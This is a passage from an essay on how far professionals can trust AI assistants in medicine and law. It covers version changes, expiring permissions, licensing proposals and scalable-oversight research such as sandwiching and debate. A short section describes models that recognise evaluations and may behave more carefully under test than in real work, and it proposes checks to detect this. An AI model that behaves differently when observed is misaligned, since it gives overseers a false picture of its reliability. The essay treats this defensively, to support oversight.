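Utah's agreements are temporary. The first term lasts up to 12 months and the AI office can extend it, but a permanent system would require a change in law or agency rules. In its slides for the medical board, the state lists possible long-term models. In one, based on the path to a medical license, the FDA would evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would enforce standards afterward. Other models would keep the AI under a collaborating physician, require evidence from structured trials, or monitor each system throughout its life for harm, bias and declining performance. The state offered these as ideas for discussion and asked the board to help evaluate them.

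Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, has also argued for a licensing framework, TechTarget reports. He says standard requirements for human doctors arose to protect patients from unevenly trained practitioners, and AI that works like a clinician needs a common standard of readiness too. A common standard would help states judge many systems at once. Utah has about 40 new pilot proposals, according to its slides, and results are hard to compare when separate agreements have different phases and pass marks.

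A license for AI would have to be narrower than a doctor's. Medical boards license doctors for the whole profession and rely on them to decline work beyond their ability. Utah's pilots instead authorize one product for listed tasks, which is closer to entrusting a trainee with a single activity. A digital residency could keep that model by granting permission for one group of drugs at a time.

Structured trials would answer the College of Physicians' objection most directly. The state could randomly assign eligible requests to the AI or to ordinary physician renewal, then compare patient outcomes. If 0.1% of ordinary renewals lead to serious harm, researchers would need about 23,500 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that the AI had doubled the rate. That is far more than the 1,250 in Doctronic's first two phases, but several states running the same trial together might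 enroll enough patients.

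## Trusting an assistant that does not mature

A trial with 47,000 patients would take many months, and the developer might replace the AI model before the trial ended. Google released four versions of its Gemini Flash model between May and September 2026, according to *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026). A medical resident also changes during training, but supervisors have good reason to expect improvement. They have less reason to expect it from an AI assistant, which is an argument against trusting its record as they would trust a junior's.

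### The argument from failure to mature

1. A trainee's record predicts future work because the same person will do that work, learns from correction and has a career to lose.
2. A developer can replace a deployed AI model overnight, the model may not learn from its supervisor, and it loses nothing when it fails.
3. Therefore, an AI assistant's record supports less trust than an equally good record from a trainee.

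Patil and colleagues accept most of this argument. They write that entrusting a trainee is "developmental", because trust grows as the trainee learns from supervision and remains morally accountable for the results. An AI system does neither, and it may get worse without warning after an update. They still defend entrustment for AI, provided medical schools treat it as a separate kind of judgment from entrusting a student, who is a developing professional. An AI system is a tool whose behavior can change, so the school has to keep verifying it.

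Learning makes a record less predictive, contrary to the argument that persistence, learning and stakes each make it more so. A resident who made six mistakes in January and was corrected each time will probably make fewer in June, so the January record understates how good the resident has become. If an AI model and its work stay the same, its January record is a fair guide to June, though a supervisor who cannot teach the model also cannot expect it to improve.

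### Whether the same assistant persists

An update can make an assistant fail at cases it used to handle correctly. Yu and colleagues gave successive versions of several AI models the same instructions for grading how relevant a passage was to a search query, then compared the grades with human ones. When they replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini, the share of grades that matched fell from 55.8% to 35.6% on one of their two test sets. On 28% of all passages across both sets, the older model's grade was correct and the newer model's was not. (The paper describes the 28% as a share of the older model's correct grades, but its accuracy figures are consistent only with a share of all grades.) The older model had graded about 58% of passages correctly, and the newer model got nearly half of those wrong.

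With a different set of instructions, based on a detailed rubric, the same update raised the match rate from 39% to 45%, so the newer model was not simply worse at the task. Instructions that a firm has spent months refining for one model may therefore work badly with the next. Smaller updates did much less damage. Between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, only 2.3% of grades went from right to wrong under the simpler instructions.

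Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five updates to small open models. Each update raised average scores by between 4 and 20 percentage points, but the new models got some questions wrong that the old ones had answered correctly. On one set of programming problems, the old models had each solved between 121 and 296, and their successors failed 17 to 40 of those. In another test, an old model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and the new one chose the howler monkey. Sheng and Lu looked for a warning sign, such as low confidence, that would show which answers an update was likely to break, and found none that worked across tasks and updates.

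Other studies found more stability. *AI in respiratory care* tested six AI systems every day for a week and found no significant change in their accuracy. In *Performance stability despite iteration*, Wang, Qin and Wu (2026) gave newer versions of DeepSeek and ChatGPT the same 600 questions from a Chinese medical licensing examination that earlier versions had answered, and report stable performance. But a week is too short to include many updates, and a steady average can hide some answers improving while others get worse. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* compared answers from April 2024 and March 2025 on 12 cases. Gemini changed its answer in seven cases, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four. Some new answers were closer to medical guidelines and others were further away.

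A supervisor may not know that an assistant has changed. Zhang (2026), in *Same Name, Moving Target*, points out that the name "GPT-4" covered several releases that behaved differently, so studies of "GPT-4" did not all test the same model. In a small manual test, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that a database function written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed a security check the next. The paper suggests that the developer had silently changed its infrastructure, but random variation in the model's output could also explain a single failure.

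Firms can prevent many of these changes. Developers often let business customers choose a dated release and stay on it, which engineers call pinning a version. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends pinning where it is available, so that the customer controls when updates happen. A pinned model stays more constant than a resident, since it does not get tired, fall ill or become overconfident. But pinning lasts only until the developer withdraws the old release, and it does not cover everything that affects the work. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, counts the instructions, document search, filters and routing of requests as parts of the system being assessed. A firm that pins the model but rewrites its instructions therefore has a new assistant with no track record.

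### What memory and fine-tuning change

Developers have two main ways to make an assistant retain a supervisor's corrections. The simpler one is stored memory, which leaves the underlying model unchanged. If a partner tells an assistant that a client never accepts a notice period shorter than 90 days, the software saves a note and adds it to the assistant's instructions the next time it works for that client.

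Stored memory works well for facts and preferences but is less reliable for judgment, because the software has to retrieve the right note at the right time and the model has to apply it correctly. A junior who hears about the 90-day rule may ask why the client insists on it, learn that the client needs three months to replace a supplier, and then notice that an exclusivity clause raises the same problem. An assistant might make that connection too, but the note alone gives it no reason to. A mistaken note can also cause the same error in every later contract until someone deletes the note.

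The other method is fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on selected examples. A firm could fine-tune a model on 5,000 contracts that its partners have corrected. This changes the model's internal settings, so the lesson can affect contracts that no note describes. It can also change work that nobody meant to change. For example, a model trained on cautious partners' corrections might start to flag harmless clauses. When the developer releases a better base model, the firm usually has to fine-tune again and test the result. Stored notes are easier to move to a new model, but the experiments by Yu and colleagues give reason to expect that it will sometimes respond differently to the same text.

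Both methods make an assistant more like a trainee by letting it learn from its supervisor, but each lesson makes its past results a less reliable guide to how it performs now. Supervisors accept this with residents because experience shows that most of them improve. Nobody has comparable experience with a particular fine-tuned assistant, so the firm has to test whether each lesson helped. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) treats any change to a model, its instructions or its knowledge base as a new version. That rule is too strict for a client's new address, but sensible for a note that changes how the assistant interprets a clause.

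### Whether the developer's liability can replace a career

A model has no career to lose, but a developer that had to pay for the model's mistakes would have a reason to prevent them. The developer also has more control over the model than any supervisor has over a junior, because one correction can reach every customer.

The strength of that reason depends on how much of the harm the developer pays for. Suppose a product reviews a million contracts a year and a fault causes a mistake in one in 10,000. Each of the 100 mistakes costs a client $100,000, or $10 million in all, and the developer could remove the fault for $2 million. A developer that pays the full cost will fix it. If its agreements with clients limit liability to $5,000 per mistake, it expects to pay $500,000, and liability alone gives it no reason to spend $2 million.

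In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) propose licensing clinical AI much as states license doctors and dividing liability by function. According to Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, the supervising clinician and institution would be liable when the AI has a restricted license or performs a riskier function. Developers would become liable as the AI's autonomy increases, for example in lower-risk work. Developer liability makes sense where no clinician sees the individual case. But developers would have the least at stake in the riskiest work, where a supervisor might miss most of their product's mistakes.

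Even full liability for the developer cannot do everything that a career does. A resident discharging a patient at the end of a long shift may recheck the drug list because a mistake could lead to a complaint. Liability affects what a developer does in the months before a release, not what the model does with one patient's drug list. It can therefore justify more trust in a product's average performance, but not an assumption that the assistant will take extra care with important cases.

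### A record that depends on the mix of work

Besides differing from a trainee in persistence, learning and stakes, an assistant has uneven ability across tasks, so its overall record can change when the mix of work changes, even if the model stays the same. Zhao describes an earlier evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. If 90% of a user's questions had been of the first kind, about 87% of the answers would have been correct. With an even mix, about 73% would have been correct.

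Two law firms could therefore accurately report very different results with the same assistant. A firm that relies on another's experience should ask what kinds of contract that experience involved. Juniors' performance also varies by task, but a partner who has worked with many juniors has a fair idea of what they find difficult. An assistant can fail in places where no partner would look, such as a table that continues onto a second page.

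### The same mistake in every copy

If one copy of an AI model misunderstands a rule, every copy does, whereas a resident's misunderstanding is usually not shared by the other residents. In December 2025, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, recalled the software in all 3,067 vehicles running it. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), published by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, cars that had stopped for a school bus would sometimes drive on while its lights were still flashing. Long-standing features intended to keep the cars from blocking buses began to cause this behavior only after an August 2025 release changed how the software predicted what other vehicles would do.

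Nobody could have predicted the fault from the cars' record with school buses before that release. Police issued 12 citations, and no collisions occurred. The first known case was on September 22. Waymo's engineers identified the behavior in October, and the company updated all 3,067 cars between November 5 and November 17. No profession could retrain that many people in two weeks and be sure that all of them had changed.

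An incident two months later shows how a human error differs. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker a message asking whether the bus had active signals. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by US accident investigators, the worker replied "No" and the car drove past. The worker's mistake affected one car. The incident also shows that a system can escalate correctly and still fail because the human answers wrongly.

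Shared errors make the worst outcome larger even when the average number of errors stays the same. Suppose that 100 associates each review 50 contracts containing an unusual clause, and each associate has a 2% chance of misreading the clause in all 50. On average, 100 of the 5,000 contracts will be wrong. If one AI model reviews all 5,000 with the same 2% chance of misreading the clause, the average is still 100, but there is a 98% chance that every contract is right and a 2% chance that every contract is wrong. A firm could survive 100 unhappy clients but not 5,000, so it needs to check some of the assistant's work before a whole batch takes effect, even after a long run of good results.

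### When a model recognizes a test

An assistant may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Since 2025, AI developers have reported that their models sometimes write during evaluations that the situation looks like a test. The remark does no harm on its own, but if a model is more careful in tests than at work, its test results will make it look better than it is.

Medical residents also behave better when the attending is watching, so supervisors talk to nurses and look at results from unsupervised nights. A product can behave differently under observation without any awareness. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. More tests of the same kind would have made the false result look more certain.

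A firm can check whether an assistant does better when tested by comparing its test results with its real work. Suppose it makes two serious errors in 1,000 test contracts and 12 in 1,000 real ones. Chance would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time. The real contracts might be harder, so the firm should give the assistant 1,000 real contracts it has already handled, this time as an obvious test, and compare the answers. If the assistant does better the second time, the firm should disregard its test results and rely on checks of real work.

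### The case for trusting a tested model more

A firm may have reason to trust an assistant that does not mature, because an AI model is easier to test before use than any trainee. The firm can test the model on rare and dangerous cases that a junior might not meet in ten years, and repeat all the tests when a new version arrives. If the firm then keeps using that exact version, the system doing the work is the same one that passed the tests.

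For routine work, an AI assistant's record may be stronger evidence than a trainee's. A partner usually decides to trust an associate after seeing a few dozen pieces of work, done while the associate was still changing. An AI assistant's failure to mature means that evidence about it can suddenly stop applying, but not that the evidence was weak until then.

The number of tests can still mislead. Zhao distinguishes testing meant to find faults from testing meant to estimate how often a system will fail in use. A classic study of nine large IBM software products found that about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. By Zhao's arithmetic, removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2, ten times as many. A developer that advertises thousands of corrected faults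 may have done little to reduce the failures a particular firm sees.

Tests can also duplicate each other. Suppose a firm tests an assistant on 1,000 contracts, but its clients drew them all up from 20 templates, and the assistant always gets a template either right or wrong. The firm has effectively run only 20 tests. If the assistant makes no errors, the upper bound on its error rate for new templates is about 14%, compared with 0.3% if the 1,000 contracts had been independent.

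### Permission with an expiry date

If the evidence for trusting an assistant can go out of date, the permission based on it should expire too. Xu and colleagues describe an AI system's autonomy as "a bounded, revocable permission rather than a permanent property of a model". In Zhao's example, a company would accept one version of a customer-service assistant, for one kind of billing dispute and one group of customers, only if it were 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of conversations would end in a serious failure. The decision would apply for a stated period and lapse after specified changes. Nobody has yet fully tested either proposal, but they make clear what entrustment can mean for a system that does not mature. The table adapts the idea to a law firm.

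| Term of the permission | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | One dated model release, with the firm's current instructions, memory and search settings |
| Task | Flag clauses that expose a client to unlimited liability |
| Setting | Supplier contracts in English, under English law, worth less than £1 million |
| Supervision | A solicitor checks a random 10% before the advice goes out |
| Expiry | After six months, or when any part of the version changes |
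| Tests after an update | Past contracts with known answers, then new contracts that a solicitor checks in full |
| Automatic withdrawal | After one missed clause, or a changed answer on a control contract |

Permission to use an assistant should specify the setting, because evidence from one setting may not apply in another, even when the software stays the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of self-driving vehicles with a safe record in autumn and winter. An assessor cannot assume that this record represents spring and summer equally well. An assistant that works on contracts would face a similar change if the firm started taking construction clients.

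A firm can withdraw part of an assistant's permission. In 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because the software might let them drive into standing water on faster roads. According to NHTSA (2026), Waymo did not yet have a permanent remedy when it reported the fault, so it restricted where and in what weather the cars could operate. A firm that finds an assistant unreliable on contracts with handwritten changes could likewise stop giving it those contracts and leave the rest of its permission in place.

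A law firm could check for silent changes in its assistant by giving it the same 20 contracts every morning and investigating if an answer changed. It should first run them several times on one day to learn how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box Large Language Models in Healthcare* compares this kind of monitoring to the way medical laboratories regularly run samples with known values to check their machines.

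The firm also needs a record of changes to the assistant. Engineers call a product "proven in use" when its history in one setting supports its use in another. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) cites a recommendation that software at the two most demanding safety levels have a million hours of operation, at least two years of experience, and detailed documentation of even minor changes. Few law firms need that much evidence, but a firm can count a contract review toward a version's record only if it knows which version did the review.

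This arrangement takes time. A firm that retested every release of Gemini Flash in mid-2026 would have done so four times in about three and a half months. It could reasonably skip some releases, but an old version may lack security fixes or make errors that a newer one avoids. Retesting is quickest when the firm has prepared its test contracts in advance.

### How hospitals recheck qualified doctors

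Professions already have arrangements for overseeing people whom nobody expects to improve much. When a surgeon with 20 years of experience joins a US hospital, the hospital grants privileges only for listed procedures. It usually watches the first cases closely, reviews later results, and reconsiders the privileges every two or three years. It can suspend the privileges if patients are at risk. These arrangements include nearly all the terms in the table, apart from the version number.

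Hospital privileges are a better model for AI than residency because they do not depend on the surgeon improving. The hospital checks whether a surgeon, working with a particular team and equipment, still gets acceptable results. But it can wait two years between formal reviews because a surgeon's skill seldom changes overnight. If it reviewed an AI system on the same schedule, it might replace the system several times between reviews.

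Temporary doctors are a closer comparison for an assistant that will be in use only briefly. A hospital may need a doctor for two weeks, which is too short to build up a record of their work. It relies instead on a license, references and a limited set of duties, and gives the doctor a quick introduction to local procedures. This works partly because medical training and licensing guarantee minimum competence across ordinary tasks. A good benchmark score doesn't guarantee this for an AI assistant, so a firm needs to run its own test before using the assistant, even for a short period.

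Periodic recertification deals with knowledge that decays or goes out of date. Many specialists have to keep studying and pass further assessments to remain certified. An unchanged model does not lose knowledge, but laws and medical guidelines change. An assistant that correctly applied last year's rule on notice periods could be wrong on every contract after a change in the law. A permission therefore needs an expiry date as well as a test after each update.

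### Licensing AI and planning its changes

A single firm or hospital cannot do all this testing well. Bressman and colleagues would move part of it to a national system. An AI product would take the equivalent of national board examinations, then complete a supervised "residency" in health systems with the expertise to evaluate it. Its license would list its approved functions, its level of autonomy in each, and the patients it could serve. Each hospital would decide which of those functions to permit and could deactivate the model if its results fell below a set standard. According to Penn LDI's summary of the proposal, developers would also rerun updated benchmarks every year, and a public database would list disciplined models.

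The best part of this proposal is that it combines a national license with local privileges. National examiners have the resources to run large tests, and a hospital can check whether the product works with its own patients and records. The annual test is the weakest part. If a product passes in January and its developer changes the model in March, the new model would be used to treat patients for ten months on the basis of the old model's result.

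How easily a licensing board can restrict AI also matters. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, would create a board of technologists and clinicians and require a two-thirds vote for any rule that restricts what AI may do or limits entry to the market. By contrast, one worried supervisor can usually stop a trainee. The two-thirds requirement would protect developers from hostile doctors, but it would also prevent a majority short of two-thirds from passing a rule against a product it believed was dangerous.

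The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has a way to deal with updates to AI medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for authorization. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what risks they carry. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, a company might plan to retrain its lung nodule detection program using scans from a new type of machine, and commit to releasing the new version only if it still finds a stated share of the nodules.

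The FDA's approach fixes the standard before anyone sees the new version's results, which makes disappointing results harder to excuse. It suits a narrow device whose manufacturer controls every part. Bressman and colleagues note that most of the more than 1,000 AI tools the FDA has cleared are for narrow tasks. A general assistant may combine one company's model, another's fine-tuning and a third's plug-ins. The company that sells the assistant may not know what the model's developer will change next, so it cannot describe the change in advance, but it can still commit to the tests any new version must pass.

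### An upgrade after 1,000 clean reviews

Suppose a law firm's AI assistant flags clauses that expose clients to unlimited liability. Solicitors have fully checked 1,000 of its reviews and found no serious error, so the firm has begun to check only a sample. We assume that the solicitors would have noticed any error and that the contracts are independent tests. The developer then releases a new version and will soon withdraw the old one. The firm has to decide how much of the old version's record it can use to judge the new one.

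| What the firm has | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|
| The 1,000 contracts and their correct answers | Yes, as a test for the new version |
| Instructions and stored notes | Yes, but their effect on the new version needs testing |
| Solicitors' measured catch rates | Partly, since the new version may make different kinds of error |
| The 0.3% upper bound on the error rate | No, because it describes the old version |
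| Permission to check only a sample | No, until the new version passes its tests |

The contracts with known answers are the most valuable item. The firm can run the new version on all 1,000 and look only at the reviews that differ from the old ones. If the new version misses a clause that the old one found, the firm knows where the update made the assistant worse. The new version may also flag a clause that everyone had overlooked, which means the old record contained an error.

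Even after a clean rerun, the firm should not restore the permission until solicitors have checked some of the new version's reviews of current work before they reach clients. The firm may have adjusted its instructions over the years to suit the contracts in the rerun, and newer contracts may contain different clauses.

The old record can reduce how many of these fresh checks the firm needs. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out how far an assessor can rely on an old system when judging its replacement. The method uses the assessor's confidence in the old system's error rate and in the claim that the new system is no worse. It then finds the highest average error rate consistent with those beliefs. Before any test of the new system, that rate is:

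1 − (c − a) × (1 − p)

Here p is the upper bound on the old system's error rate, a is the chance that the bound is wrong, and c is the confidence that the new system is no worse. For the law firm, p is 0.3% and a is 5%. If the clean rerun makes the partners 90% confident that the new version is no worse, the result is 1 − 0.85 × 0.997, or about 15%. It is so high because the method assumes that the new version could fail every time if the partners' beliefs are wrong.

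New reviews that find no errors quickly rule out such extreme failures. The table applies the method to the firm. The last column ignores the old record and starts from the less cautious assumption that every error rate is equally likely.

| Fresh reviews with no serious error | Expected error rate, using the old record cautiously | Expected error rate, using fresh reviews alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 50% |
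| 50 | 0.42% | 1.9% |
| 100 | 0.36% | 1.0% |
| 300 | 0.32% | 0.33% |
| 1,000 | 0.31% | 0.10% |

The old record helps most in the first 100 or so reviews, and after about 300 it adds almost nothing. The cautious estimate never falls below 0.3%, because it depends on the bound from the old system. The partners must judge how confident they are that the new version is no worse, but the result is not very sensitive to that judgment. If they were only 70% confident, the estimate after 100 clean reviews would be 0.47% instead of 0.36%. Littlewood and colleagues also warn against treating the old system's results as the new one's, which would give an overly optimistic answer even if the assessor were certain that the new system is better.

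The firm should therefore suspend sampling on the day of the upgrade and rerun the 1,000 contracts through the new version. If it makes no serious error, solicitors should check its next 100 reviews in full and then return to sampling. At 15 minutes each, those checks take 25 hours, compared with 250 hours to build a new record of 1,000. If the firm had to delete the old contracts for confidentiality, it has little basis for 90% confidence and should check about 300 reviews.

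If the rerun reveals missed clauses, the partners should not restore the permission just because the average has improved. They should find out what the missed clauses have in common and keep contracts with that feature under full review, or on the old version while it is still available. A general warning signal would be a poor way to choose which contracts to send back. When Sheng and Lu sent the riskiest-looking 10% of cases to the old model, only one of the three examples they highlighted showed a clear gain in overall accuracy.

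## Supervising work one could not do oneself

A solicitor checking an AI assistant's contract reviews may be tired or rushed, but would recognize a missed clause if someone pointed it out. Other supervisors could stare at an error for an hour and still not see it. A family doctor might receive an AI diagnosis of a disease the doctor has never met, or a general lawyer might receive an AI opinion on Brazilian tax. A short argument suggests that sign-off is then worthless:

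1. A supervisor's approval certifies only what the supervisor can judge.
2. Some of the work that AI assistants do is beyond the supervisor's judgment.
3. Therefore, the supervisor's approval of that work certifies nothing about whether it is right.

The supervisor would still be accountable for the work. But a lighter workload would not make their approval better evidence that the work is sound, and planting errors would only confirm that the supervisor catches almost none of them.

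### Whether AI work is already beyond its supervisors

The clearest evidence comes from diagnosis. In October 2026 *Science* published a test of MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that asks about a patient, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as results arrive. It reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

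These cases were simulated, and Microsoft compared its system with individual physicians, whereas a hospital can send a baffling patient to a team of specialists. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital. Another paper in *Science* tested an older model, OpenAI's o1, partly on real emergency department cases. According to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), o1 also consistently outperformed physicians.

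Microsoft's results rule out supervising such a system by having the doctor work through the case alone and overrule the AI if their answers differ. If the doctor is right in 36% of cases and the AI in 83%, only the doctor is right in at most 17% of cases, and at that maximum only the AI is right in 64%. So when exactly one of them is right, it is the AI at least 79% of the time (64 ÷ 81).

However, the study measured how well doctors produce a diagnosis, while the argument is about how well they can judge one. Doctors who would never have thought of a rare disease may see that it fits once the AI names it. They could then improve on the AI, but only if they corrected more of its mistakes than they introduced. In 100 cases like Microsoft's, 83 of the AI's diagnoses are right. A doctor who wrongly overrules 5% of those loses about four correct diagnoses, and so has to correct at least five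 of the 17 wrong ones to improve on the AI.

### Doctors supervising a diagnostic AI

Google has tested how doctors perform when they review an AI's diagnoses. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a system that interviews patients by text but may not give them individual medical advice. It takes a history, lists possible diagnoses, and asks further questions to choose between them. A separate AI agent screens each reply and rewrites any that contains advice. The system then writes a medical note and drafts a message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps.

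An experienced primary care doctor reviews all this later, on a screen that shows the note beside the full transcript. The doctor can edit the note and the message, then either approve the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. The doctor remains accountable for the decision.

The researchers compared g-AMIE with 20 doctors who had recently qualified as primary care physicians and with a group of ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants, who often work under a doctor's supervision. Actors played the same 60 patients for g-AMIE and both human groups. Like g-AMIE, the human groups had to withhold advice and write notes for review. The 20 overseeing doctors had a median of 12 years' experience. They did not know whether a person or the AI had done the interview, and the researchers told them to act as if they were responsible for the patient. Other doctors then rated the results.

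| Result | g-AMIE | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual medical advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Ranked the correct diagnosis first | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Overseer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Overseer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |
| Raters approved of the overall quality after review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

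(An AI rater scored the second row by comparing each diagnosis with the condition in the actor's script.)

Supervising g-AMIE produced better results than supervising either human group, and it took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study. But the better results came mostly from g-AMIE's work rather than from the review. The overseers' edits improved its diagnoses in four of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. If edits were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5% of the time. Vedadi and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement after edits across several measures of quality. The same overseers improved the early-career doctors' diagnoses in 12 cases.

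The overseers did much better with invented details. Both the AI and the human groups put some in their notes, and the humans misremembered things at least as often as the AI. In one case g-AMIE left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Vedadi and colleagues report that overseers consistently corrected such mistakes, which they could do by comparing the note with the transcript. This requires care but no more diagnostic skill than the AI has.

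The argument from limited skill predicts this pattern, but the study is too artificial to settle the matter. None of the clinicians had practiced working this way. Overseers couldn't question the patient, though several wanted to. They also shortened g-AMIE's long notes, sometimes by deleting its reasons for the diagnosis, and the raters may have marked them down for a harmless change of style. Even so, a hospital that adopted this arrangement should measure how often the doctor's edits help, rather than assume that the doctor's approval makes the diagnosis more accurate.

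### How professions approve work they cannot judge

Professionals have long had to approve work they could not do themselves, which they have done by judging something other than the work itself.

When a surgeon takes up an operation that nobody else at the hospital knows how to do, the hospital brings in an outside surgeon, called a proctor, to watch the first few cases. The head of surgery cannot judge the operation but can check the proctor's credentials and read the proctor's report. Similarly, under the comments to the ABA's rule on competence, a lawyer can take on work in an unfamiliar field by associating with a lawyer who is competent in it.

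Proctoring can fail because the proctor sees only a few cases, and often easy ones. In 2008 a surgeon in Washington State who had done two robotic prostate removals under a proctor did the next one alone. The patient, Fred Taylor, was obese and had previously had abdominal surgery, and the robot's manufacturer advised beginners not to operate on such patients. He suffered severe complications, and the lawsuit, *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical*, reached the state's supreme court. Manufacturers also pay many proctors, which gives the proctors a reason to approve the surgeons they observe.

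A general law firm could use the same method by paying a tax specialist to examine an AI assistant's first 50 tax opinions. This works for tasks that the supervisor can't do but others in the profession can. If the AI is better than every available specialist, no one can act as proctor.

Before a US audit firm issues its opinion on a public company, a partner who took no part in the audit must review it. This partner examines the team's main judgments, such as where it thought the accounts were most likely to be wrong, and checks whether the file supports its conclusions, but doesn't repeat the tests.

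The weakness of this method is that the audit team writes the file, so the reviewer may miss an inconsistency if the team left out the fact that would reveal it. An AI assistant can write a complete and orderly file for a wrong conclusion in minutes, so coherence is even weaker evidence about its work. The reviewer also needs the power to insist that objections be resolved. In 2001, the audit firm Arthur Andersen took Carl Bass, a partner in its technical standards group, off Enron matters after Enron complained about his objections to its accounting, and Enron collapsed that December.

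A judge usually cannot tell whether a toxicologist is right about a chemical, so courts examine the expert's method. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to consider whether the expert's technique has been tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong, and whether the field accepts it. A hospital could ask most of these questions about a diagnostic AI. The error rate is the most useful, because the hospital can measure it on past patients whose diagnosis eventually became clear.

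General acceptance of a method is a poor safeguard if the whole field is mistaken. For decades, US courts heard testimony from FBI examiners who matched hairs under a microscope. In 2015 the FBI reported that examiners had made erroneous statements in 257 of the 268 trials it had reviewed in which this testimony was used against the defendant. A sound method can also give a wrong result in a particular case, and a judge who has looked only at the method will not notice.

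Adversarial argument gives courts another safeguard. A judge who knows no engineering can often decide between two engineers, because each side has a strong reason to find the other's mistakes and explain them simply. The judge can then compare how well each side answers the other's criticisms. This fails when one side has much better lawyers or when both experts share a false belief. A confident witness may also be more persuasive than a careful one. Two AI assistants built on the same model would be especially likely to share a false belief.

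These practices show that the argument's opening premise is too strong if "judge" means judging the work directly. A head of surgery who has never done a particular operation can still have good evidence that a colleague does it well. But in every case somebody has to be able to judge the indirect evidence, such as a proctor's record or an error rate. The reliability of an approval based on such evidence depends on how closely the evidence tracks whether the work is right.

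### Scalable oversight: testing whether non-experts can supervise

AI researchers study the same problem under the name of scalable oversight, which covers methods for judging AI work that the human judge could not produce or fully check unaided. They have an advantage over courts and hospitals because they can choose questions whose answers they already know, hide the answers from the judge, and count how often the judge is right.

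One kind of test, often called sandwiching, puts the AI between two groups of people:

1. Researchers choose a task on which the AI does better than non-experts and worse than experts.
2. The non-experts try to get correct answers out of the AI, without help from the experts.
3. The experts, or an answer key, score the results.

If the non-experts' answers come close to the experts' standard, the same method might still work once AI is better than the experts and nobody can score it. Bowman and colleagues ran an early version in 2022. People who could chat with an unreliable AI model did better than they did alone, and better than the model alone, on exam questions and on questions about long passages they had little time to read.

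Later results have been less encouraging. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies that compared more elaborate kinds of help with simply consulting the model. In the second, the researchers recruited more committed participants and let them check the model's claims with unrestricted internet searches. None of the aids gave an overall advantage in either study. One obstacle is confirmation bias, people's tendency to favor evidence for what they already believe. Another is that a very accurate model is hard to outperform, as the doctors overseeing g-AMIE found.

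### Weaker models training stronger ones

Researchers have also studied whether a weak supervisor can train a strong model without limiting it to the supervisor's level. Since nobody has superhuman models and superhuman graders to compare, they use a small AI model in place of the human supervisor. The small model labels a set of examples, making many mistakes, and they train a larger model on those labels. They then compare the larger model with an identical one trained on correct labels.

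Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time and the large model reaches 90% when it learns from correct labels. If it reaches 78% when it learns from the small model's labels, it has recovered 60% of the gap:

(78 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60) = 0.60

A large student model can outdo its weaker teacher because it already knows a lot before this training. The labels mostly show it which task to do, and the teacher's random mistakes partly cancel out. In OpenAI's experiments, which Burns and colleagues first released in 2023, GPT-4 learned from a model about as good as GPT-2 and came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. It recovered much less of its full ability on some other tasks.

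This result is only mildly reassuring for a professional supervisor. It suggests that an AI model trained by fallible people need not inherit all their errors, but the model can still learn mistakes that follow a pattern. For example, a model trained on the approvals of doctors who always prefer short notes may learn to leave out information a patient needs. The method is also for developers, so a hospital that receives a finished diagnosis still has to decide whether to act on it.

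### Debate

Debate is the method closest to courtroom practice. As Irving and colleagues first proposed it in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge picks the winner. The hope is that pointing out a lie is easier than defending one.

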